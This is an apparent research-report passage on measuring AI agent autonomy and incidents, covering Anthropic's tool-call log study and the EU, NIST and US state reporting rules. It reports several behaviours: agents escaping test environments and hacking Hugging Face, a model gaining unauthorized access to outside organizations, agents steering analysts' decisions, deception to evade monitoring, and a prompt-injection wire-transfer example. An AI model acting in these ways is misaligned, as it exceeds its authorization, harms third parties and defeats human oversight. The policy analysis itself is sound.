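With real data, the analyst would also have to pick out the incidents that happened at large US companies, which is difficult because many reports don't identify the company that ran the agent.

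Even a perfect count of companies that deploy agents would not show changes in how much they use them. In KPMG's surveys, the share of companies deploying agents barely changed between the first and second quarters of 2026, but the share orchestrating several agents across their work doubled from 9 to 18 percent, so companies' agents may have been doing much more work. Developers' logs can help because they record what agents do, including how often they act.

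## Counting agents by their actions in a developer's logs

A company that runs a model receives every tool call the model makes, which is far more detail than a survey can collect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used such logs and found that 0.8 percent of agents' tool calls appeared to be irreversible. If every task took a hundred calls, the share of tasks with at least one irreversible call could be between 0.8 and 80 percent, depending on how those calls were spread across tasks.

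### A sample of a million tool calls

Anthropic defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. To cover a broad range of uses, the researchers examined traffic on the company's public API, through which thousands of customers build their own products on Claude. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session, so the researchers analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls individually. They also studied Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, in more depth because they could follow its sessions from start to finish.

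| What the API logs showed | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The work was software engineering | Nearly 50% |
| The agent appeared to have a safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A person appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

No field other than software accounted for more than a few percent of tool calls. But Anthropic recognizes that sampling by tool call overrepresents work that takes many steps. If a software task needed five times as many calls as a task in any other field, software could make up half of the calls but only one-sixth of the tasks.

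### How Claude labeled the calls

Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting customers' data by hand, so Claude assigned the labels. For each call, it processed the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far and chose a category or an opt-out such as "not inferable." It also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. The researchers set no fixed criteria for each score, so they recommend using them only to compare actions with one another.

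The researchers checked the labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation might contain a user's message only because the system was moderating it. The 73 percent is therefore an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the logs. If one in ten of those labels were wrong, the true share would be about 66 percent. Customers may also review an agent's work later, outside the logs, which would raise the share.

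The 0.8 percent figure is more sensitive to labeling errors because it is so small. The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects it. If Claude mislabeled just 0.4 percent of reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would account for half of the published figure. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6 percent.

It is also hard to agree on what "irreversible" means. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) graded 536 agent tools on a five-step scale of reversibility. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft ones, and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo. The disagreements were about questions such as whether outsiders might have seen a change and who had the authority to reverse it. Their rules put content that an agent deliberately sends to outsiders in the least reversible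 class, even if someone can delete it later. This would include comments on public software projects, and coding agents post many of those.

"Human involvement" also covers a wide range of supervision, since both new and experienced users could count as a human in the loop. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns instead of 5. They had moved from approving actions to watching for trouble, which would be a higher level of autonomy on Feng's scale.

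A person who is present may be a weak check on an agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent that the researchers had randomly assigned to favor one option. The analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. Agents may also produce too much for people to check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues estimated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that even the company's non-technical staff would need half of the work week to read everything their agents produced.

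### From one call to a whole run

A company deciding whether to let an agent work unattended needs to know how often a run includes an action that can't be undone. If each call has the same chance *p* of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that a run of *n* calls includes at least one irreversible call is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses *p* = 0.008. Its last two columns show the lowest and highest possible shares of runs with an irreversible call if the runs are of equal length but the calls aren't assumed to be independent.

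| Calls per run | If calls are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 38 | 26% | 0.8% | 30% |
| 46 | 31% | 0.8% | 37% |
| 100 | 55% | 0.8% | 80% |

An example with 1,000 runs of 100 calls each shows where the limits come from. Of the 100,000 calls, 800 are irreversible. Those 800 calls could make up the whole of eight runs, in which case 0.8 percent of runs include an irreversible call, or they could be spread one per run across 800 runs, in which case 80 percent do.

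These run lengths are realistic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. The 38 comes from *Agents for Everyone* (2026), which describes workshops where curators of biological data used Claude Code, and the 46 comes from a collection of GitHub logs. Both are averages, and real sessions vary in length, so the figures that assume independence would be somewhat lower than 26 and 31 percent for real sessions.

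Independence is unrealistic because an agent's purpose largely determines its actions. An agent that sends invoices takes irreversible actions in every run, perhaps dozens of them, while one that edits files in a sealed test environment may never take any. This clustering would pull the share of hundred-call runs with at least one irreversible action below 55 percent. Other agents make many harmless calls before taking one irreversible step, such as sending a report they have drafted, which would push the share up. Calls also affect later calls, since an agent may retry a call after an error. The 55 percent figure is therefore an illustration and should not be quoted as a finding.

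Replacing the assumption with a count of affected runs requires logs that group calls by run and mark the irreversible ones. Failure rates per session and per call can differ widely. In the workshop analysis of 153 sessions and 5,816 tool calls, 75 sessions, or 49 percent, had failures. If each of those sessions had involved a single bad call, only 1.3 percent of calls would have been bad.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides linked records on a much larger scale. It contains 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agents from public repositories, with the arguments and result of each of their 28.5 million tool calls. It includes failed sessions, which matter for studying incidents. Almost all the sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot agent, and someone would still have to label the irreversible calls. But outsiders could check those labels against the original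 records, which they can't do with Anthropic's API sample.

Even with linked logs, the share of runs that include an irreversible action depends on what counts as a run. Richards and colleagues use "session" for one execution of the agent, and a task can include several sessions. Other studies use the word for the whole conversation. The GitHub data has about 46 calls per session and 78 per task. If each call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, counting tasks instead of sessions would raise the share from 31 to 47 percent.

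### Longer turns in Claude Code

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as evidence that better models weren't the only cause. Users may have come to trust the tool more or given it more ambitious work. The figure declined somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so a change in who uses the product may be enough to raise or lower it.

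Duration is also a weak measure of independence. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reported a 99.9th percentile duration of 94 minutes in its own Claude Code data from spring 2026, but that includes idle time. One of the longest runs lasted more than three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another agent just checked something every ten minutes. Using faster models or splitting the work among several agents also shortens turns without giving the user more control.

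Agent hours have the same problem. Wilmers and colleagues found that interactive agent hours at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 by August 2026. A company that ran six agents in parallel for an hour could report six agent hours, but it would report fewer if it gave the same work to a single fast agent.

### What counts as an action

A chatbot that can search the web is an agent under the February study's definition, because a search is a call to an outside service. The 2025 AI Agent Index would exclude it because it lacks write access. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses a narrower definition than the February study, requiring tool use in a loop. A program that makes one tool call at a point its programmer chose would meet only the February study's definition.

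Counting searches as actions makes agents look safer per action, because a search rarely does anything irreversible. If a third of the sampled calls only read or searched, and none of those was irreversible, excluding them would raise the irreversible share from 0.8 to 1.2 percent.

Tool calls are an attractive measure of exposure for incident rates because developers can count them automatically and because, unlike a count of companies, they reflect how heavily agents are used. But the amount of work per call varies. An agent can rename fifty files with fifty calls or with one call that runs a script. If a new model uses scripts more often, the number of calls falls and the incident rate per call rises, even though the same files are at risk. This matters for coding agents because shell commands, which can do almost anything, made up 37 percent of the calls in the GitHub data. Incident rates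 per call are safest for comparing agents that use the same tools for similar work.

Anthropic's random sample gives shares but not the total number of calls, so a researcher with a list of Claude incidents still couldn't calculate how many happened per million calls.

### Measurements from outside

One company's logs exclude agents built on other models, which may do different work for different customers. The logs also don't reliably show whether an action had real effects. Many of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security evaluations, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades Claude ordered went through. Removing suspected evaluations wouldn't solve this, because some actions during evaluations have reached real websites, as Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes.

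*How are AI agents used?* (2026), by Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, measures agents without any developer's logs. It catalogs 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Claude sorted these tools too, by whether they read, reason or act, but 14 human experts each labeled 100 of them and agreed with Claude 81 percent of the time. Tools that act rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026.

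That increase is in the tools developers install, which may differ from the tools their agents use. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the servers (the packages in which developers distribute these tools) and counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. Installing a package with nine editing tools and one search tool therefore adds nine uses of tools that act, even if the agent only searches.

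In Stein's comparison with other studies, software accounted for 67 percent of published tools, 90 percent of server downloads, and nearly 50 percent of tool calls in Anthropic's data. Programming accounted for 58 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. Software is the largest use in all four, but the figures cover different populations and use different units, so nobody can convert one into another.

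*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting its code instead of usage logs. This could reveal what an agent's design permits it to do, but not how often people use it that way.

Outsiders have begun to get some access to the logs. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage, Anthropic collected aggregate data for them, and the groups analyzed it independently. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they look safe, so independent questions and analysis are valuable even when the company collects the data. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they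 can monitor measures including how well people oversee its own agents. Checking the 0.8 percent figure would take similar access to customers' tool calls, which are harder to share because they contain other companies' work.

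## The EU AI Act, which has no category for agents

Developers choose what to publish from their logs, but the European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, some of which will involve agents. The Act has no legal category for agents, so these reports won't provide a count of agent incidents. The duty to report is also uncertain. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* covered three incidents involving OpenAI's agents in September 2026, and the company had formally reported only one of them.

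### A definition that covers agents and spam filters

The Act regulates any "AI system," which Article 3(1) defines as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy." The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

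The European Commission, which enforces the rules for these models, considers the two definitions sufficient. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The rules for both models and systems therefore apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage."

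The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" does little to separate agents from other software. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude, on this ground, only systems designed to run entirely under manual control. A program that needs a person to supply every input still has enough autonomy if it generates an output that the person did not exactly specify. The guidelines' examples of AI systems include an email spam filter.

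The requirement to infer excludes more, including all software that only follows rules written by people. An ordinary thermostat would fall outside the Act, although it counts as an agent under the textbook definition. A plain chatbot, an email assistant, a coding agent and a robotaxi would all fall inside, and so probably would a fixed workflow in which a language model performs some of the steps. The Act's main category therefore doesn't distinguish a chatbot from a coding agent, a distinction most definitions of an agent try to make.

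The guidelines call a system's level of autonomy an important consideration when its provider, the company that develops it, designs human oversight. But once a system has qualified as an AI system, its level of autonomy doesn't put it in a separate class that anyone could count.

### One office agent and the model inside it

Suppose a company sells an office agent that runs on another company's language model and answers email, edits documents and updates customer records. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act regulates the model and the agent separately, with one set of duties for the model's developer and another for the agent's provider.

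The duties that apply to the agent depend mainly on its intended use. As a general office tool, it is probably not high-risk. It becomes high-risk if the provider intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Nannini and colleagues put agents that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness in this class. For coding and research agents, they list lighter duties, such as transparency. An agent can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine.

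The company could therefore sell the same software as two products, one for general office work and one for ranking job applicants, and only the second would be high-risk. A count of high-risk systems would show how many products companies sell for sensitive purposes, but not how many can act independently.

The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas date the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems to May 19, 2026, and point out that they create no new obligations. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it can't change what the system is for. A recruitment agent that waits for approval before each rejection is therefore in the same class as one that sends rejections itself. The two would be at different levels on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale if the approval step reflected a larger role for the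 user.

The draft guidelines also cover linked agents. Suppose the company divides recruitment among three agents, one that reads applications, one that scores them and one that sends invitations. If their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the guidelines treat the whole arrangement as one AI system. This stops a provider from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts.

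It also means that the three recruitment agents legally count as one system rather than three, but only because their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If they sorted invoices instead, the rule would not determine how many systems the company had.

Autonomy matters more to the legal status of the underlying model. The developer of a general-purpose model has extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk," either because the developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations or because the European Commission designates it. The Commission says a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive in a designation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also includes autonomous capabilities and agentic use among the risks that developers of these models should consider.

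A designation could create a series break in incident reports. If the Commission designated the office agent's model in June, its developer would then have to report serious incidents involving the model. Reports about the office agent could appear for the first time that summer even if it had been failing at the same rate all year.

### Who must report, and how quickly

The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four outcomes:

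- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Two articles of the Act require companies to report serious incidents. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system reports to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The table applies both articles to a serious incident involving the office agent.

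| | The model has systemic risk | The model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is high-risk** | The agent's provider and the model's provider both report | Only the agent's provider reports |
| **The agent is not high-risk** | Only the model's provider reports | Neither has to report under these articles |

One failure can therefore produce two reports at different offices, and an incident that occurs in five countries could produce reports in each. Adding up the reports would overstate the number of incidents unless the authorities matched the duplicates, as the Agent Incident Registry's curators do.

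It may be unclear who the provider is. *Mind The Gap* gives the example of a customer who greatly changes what a freely available language model can do by running it in a loop and connecting it to a live database. The paper argues that the Act gives no clear framework for assigning responsibility for the consequences.

Article 73 sets fixed deadlines, which run from the moment the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains them:

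- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement," meaning that it harms people's collective interests across several member states.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for any other serious incident.

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can meet the deadline with an incomplete first report. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires model providers to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days.

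The Article 73 deadlines have little practical effect yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Article 55 already applies, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

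Official totals will therefore begin with incidents involving the most powerful models, then expand in two steps as the high-risk rules take effect. A chart of all the reports will probably show a rise after December 2027, even if AI systems do no more harm than before.

### Failures outside the reporting duties

The Act's reporting duty leaves out near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that its definition of a serious incident depends mainly on realized harm. If a permission check stops the office agent from deleting a customer database, the provider has nothing to report, although some incident databases would record it. According to the draft guidance on Article 73, the Act also does not require reporting of ordinary "incidents," a term it does not define.

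The draft guidance also reads the definition narrowly enough to exclude many harmful events. The Act doesn't use the word "serious" for infringements of fundamental rights, but the guidance would make them reportable only if they significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale. A recruitment agent that excludes candidates by ethnicity would meet this test, but an agent that sends one employee's medical file to the wrong colleague probably would not.

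For property, the damage must prevent the owner from using the property for its intended purpose, and it should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. Whether the loss can be reversed also matters under the guidance. If an agent erased a shop's customer records and the shop recovered them from a backup the next day, the provider would have a good argument for not reporting the incident.

The cause of the harm matters too. The draft guidance covers harm from a system's intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not harm from users' wrong and unexpected use. If a customer gives the office agent access to every company account, the resulting harm might or might not be covered. A developer can't foresee an agent's individual steps, because the agent works them out as it goes, and *Mind The Gap* objects to the foreseeability test on that ground. But the developer can often foresee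 the kinds of damage that the agent's permissions allow.

Suppose the office agent fails 100 times in a year. Safeguards block 70 of the failures, 25 do minor harm and 5 do serious harm. A database that accepts near misses could record all 100. The Act would require reports on the 5 that did serious harm if the agent were high-risk or its model posed systemic risk, and on none otherwise.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes this as unclear, because the attack arguably caused none of the four kinds of harm in the definition of a serious incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) treats the incident as reportable but warns that future ones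 may not be. Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, which supports reporting, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance is not binding.

OpenAI filed no formal report on the other two events that Euractiv covered. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum, and in the other they used RubyGems, a public software registry. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days in May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI described its agents' tasks there as harmless and could not confirm researchers' claims that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

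Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. If so, a count of formal reports would include only one of the three known events. A company that interpreted the term more broadly would look worse in official statistics even if its agents behaved identically.

### Neutral definitions and reports that can't be sorted

Lawmakers left agents out of the definitions on purpose. Nannini and colleagues explain that a definition based on what a system does, rather than how engineers built it, doesn't need rewriting whenever the technology changes. They argue that the rules an agent must follow depend on the field it works in, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects.

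This is a good argument for deciding who has legal duties. An applicant who is denied a job because of her ethnicity suffers the same wrong whether an agent or a simple scoring model rejected her. A legal definition of "agent" would also go out of date quickly. The AI Agent Index had to change its entry rules after one edition, and if a law set the cutoff at, say, three tool calls, companies would be tempted to design products that make two.

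*Mind The Gap* replies that "varying levels of autonomy" misses what makes a system an agent. The paper argues that agents differ from ordinary AI systems in structure, because they use tools in a loop, rather than in degree of autonomy. It also argues that broad definitions cover systems with no special agentic risk while failing to regulate the permissions and software that let agents act. The contrast between structure and autonomy is somewhat overstated, since two agents with the same loop can need very different amounts of supervision, but it would still be useful to record whether a system had such a loop.

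Unless reports record whether a system is an agent, their totals can't show how many involve agents. Suppose a national authority receives 100 reports about high-risk systems in one year and 130 in the next. Agents might account for all 30 additional reports or none. To find out, the authority would have to choose its own definition of an agent and read every report.

The reports will also combine harms caused by an AI system's own actions with harms caused by people relying on its output. In one of the draft guidance's examples of indirect harm, an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor chooses the wrong treatment based on that reading. An agent that changed a prescription by itself could produce the same kind of report. The Agent Incident Registry separates these two kinds of events.

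The official forms could solve this problem by requiring providers to state an autonomy level, but the available descriptions don't show that they do. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes five sections in the draft form for high-risk systems, including one for data about the system. A provider might describe autonomy there without having to choose from fixed levels. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a separate form, published on November 4, 2025, for models with systemic risk. Its fields are based on the information the Code of Practice requires.

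The Commission said that second form was meant to make reporting consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). But even providers that report harms consistently can describe agents differently. If one provider calls its product an "assistant" and another calls the same kind of product an "autonomous workflow," a search for either term will miss the other provider's cases.

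A neutral definition still allows better records. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to make a full inventory of each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A provider with that inventory could easily state in an incident report whether the system was able to send messages, move money or delete files. Lawmakers could add that question to a form without making "agent" a legal category.

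### Agents that left test environments

The Act exempts research, testing and development, and lawyers disagree about whether this covers agents that escape from a test. The dispute began with two incidents during testing, the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating the two companies.

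Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act does not apply to development and testing. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service, and Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed his comments from Euronews and also reported an unnamed Commission official's reply. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so its case would meet that condition.

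In a statement to Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission also took the broader position that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model," beginning with its main training run. On this reading, a company could break the law through poor risk management before its model reached any customer, so regulators would not need to treat the escape as a product launch.

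Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the Commission has the legal powers it needs. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less sure. Gori describes the Act as product legislation and sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The broad reading seems better for preventing accidents, since a model can damage an outside system before it goes on sale. But Scannell has a point that lawmakers did not write the Act with escaping agents in mind.

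The answer would change which incidents belong in official statistics. Under Scannell's reading, an escape from a test would not be reportable even if it did serious harm. Under the unnamed official's reading, it could be reportable if it affected the EU, so two identical escapes might count differently depending on where the victims had customers. Under the lifecycle reading, the effect on the market would matter less.

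Many public records of agent incidents come from tests, including 11 of the 73 under the AI Incident Database's tag for agents. If the research exemption covered all 11, a legal dataset drawn from the same events would lose 15 percent of them before anyone assessed the severity of the harm.

The Commission has not reached a finding. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, announced in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

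As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as failures to assess risk during internal research, a view that would rely on the lifecycle reading. Even a decision against the companies might not settle the question, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

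## NIST and US state laws

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several descriptions of AI agents since January 2026, but its guidelines are voluntary and it doesn't require anyone to report incidents. California and New York do require reports, but only for the most heavily trained models, whether or not those models run agents. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the training threshold in both laws, so neither law would require a report if an agent built on one of them killed someone.

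### Four descriptions from one agency

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued by the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the most specific description. It calls agent systems "capable of planning and taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments." Such a system must contain at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding," the software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. It may also contain several sub-agents.

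The request then narrows its scope to systems that can affect "external state," meaning they can make persistent changes outside themselves. This excludes chatbots and retrieval systems, which look up documents before answering, unless someone has set them up to act autonomously.

Requiring a generative model would remove all 44 of the Agent Incident Registry's records about physical machines without one. Secondhand accounts can omit this requirement. The American National Standards Institute's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), an article about the request, describes agents as systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and act toward goals "without constant human intervention," a description that fits a robotaxi.

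On February 17, CAISI launched a program to promote technical standards, open protocols and security research for agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes agents only as "capable of autonomous actions," so autonomy is the only requirement. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives examples, such as agents that debug code, manage email and calendars, or shop for goods. These examples don't settle whether an email assistant that waits for approval is autonomous enough to count as an agent.

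NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, focuses instead on how a company can tell its agents apart from its employees and control what the agents can access. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) define agents by autonomous decision-making, taking action, limited human supervision and complex goals. Their definition doesn't require a generative model.

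The paper's description of the software the project would cover is looser. The software takes instructions, gathers more context from other sources, processes the results, and "potentially" takes some action before it responds. An agent that only reads and summarizes would therefore be in scope, while a language model on its own and retrieval systems would not. Such an agent differs little from a retrieval system, which also gathers context before it answers. The paper's flow diagram suggests one difference, that the agent may go back several times for more tools and data.

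NIST's notice inviting comments on the same paper used another definition, "software systems that use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks." Read literally, that definition includes a script that backs up files every night.

The table applies the four descriptions to five systems. The answers follow from the wording, and some are debatable.

| System | Security request | Standards initiative | Identity paper | Notice of the identity paper |
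|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup script | No: has no generative model | No: not AI | No: makes no real decisions | Yes |
| Chatbot that looks up documents | No: excluded | Probably not | No: excluded | Arguable |
| Research agent that only reads | Out of scope: changes nothing outside itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robotaxi without a generative model | No | Yes | Arguable: fits the definition better than the architecture | Yes |

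### Why these definitions don't suit a count

These descriptions work well enough for collecting advice, which is why CAISI and the NCCoE wrote them, but using them to select incidents would cause problems.

The security request concerns how to protect agents, so it asks people not to send comments about the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. An incident count with the same scope would omit the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. The test of persistent change could also exclude a research agent that harmed a customer by showing their file to another customer, because the agent might be unable to change anything outside itself.

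A broad definition of "AI agent" makes sense for identity work. A company loses very little by issuing a separate credential to a program that isn't quite an agent, but if it overlooks a real one, it may not know who deleted its files. In a statistic, however, every backup script counted as an agent raises the total and makes the incident rate look lower.

Identity systems may not provide a stable unit for counting agents. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. Suppose a company's agent completes 1,000 tasks in a month and has five incidents. The company has five incidents for one agent if the identity is fixed, but five per 1,000 agents if each task gets a new identity.

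Still, the project could eventually produce better data than any of NIST's definitions. Booth and colleagues want logs that link each action to the agent that took it and to any user the agent was acting for. A company with such logs could count its agents' actions and identify the agent involved in an incident. The initial project would cover only agents inside businesses and government agencies, not personal agents or those from untrusted outside sources.

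### NIST's work on incidents since February

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reported wide agreement among commenters that agents present new security threats and that familiar cybersecurity practices need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. Other commenters proposed a shared database of AI vulnerabilities.

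NIST's slides from a May 14 workshop help explain the complaint. The slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), propose two categories. In one of them, an "AI cybersecurity incident," the AI is the object of an attack. The working definition covers an occurrence that jeopardizes a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority." A coding agent that deletes its employer's database may have had permission for every command it ran, in which case the definition would not cover the deletion.

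The deletion would instead be an "AI-induced incident," in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. This very broad category includes help with a bioweapon, hallucinations and chatbots that encourage delusions, and it does not separate agents from other AI systems. Raunak and Cihon also suggest that guidance might cover only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety, which would exclude most database deletions.

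A hijacked agent fits both categories. If hidden instructions in a web page make an agent wire money to a stranger, the agent is both the target of the attack and the system that acted. The slides list such prompt injection under attacks on AI. The Agent Incident Registry would probably record the same event as one in which the agent acted, so an analyst would have to reread the cases to convert NIST's categories into the registry's causal roles.

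Neither the slides nor the earlier documents propose an official count of agent incidents or a measure of deployment. The closest they come is a question in the January request about how to track the volume of agent traffic on the open internet over time. That figure would be useful but limited, because one agent can load hundreds of pages to complete a single task, while another can work all day inside a company's systems without appearing in internet traffic.

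NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the current web page for the identity project, replaces "AI agents" with "SI agents" ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence") but keeps nearly the same definition. Searches for "AI agent" will therefore miss some federal activity.

### What California and New York require

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to a "frontier model," which it defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one that a developer has trained on broad data and designed for general use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Under both laws, the model's developer must report a "critical safety incident," of which there are four kinds:

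- someone accesses, changes or steals the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and does harm;
- loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

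A catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or committed a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision."

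That last condition is the closest either law comes to describing an agent. If an unsupervised agent hacked a bank and did $1.2 billion in damage, the developer would have to report it. If a criminal approved each step of the same attack, the condition would not apply, and the developer might not have to report it. Neither law specifies how much supervision is "meaningful."

An earlier version of New York's act went further. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a reportable safety incident if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. That would have covered some near misses by agents. The amended act has no such trigger. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original applied only to models whose computing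 costs exceeded $100 million, a condition the final version dropped to match California's law.

The two laws still differ in ways that affect their totals.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
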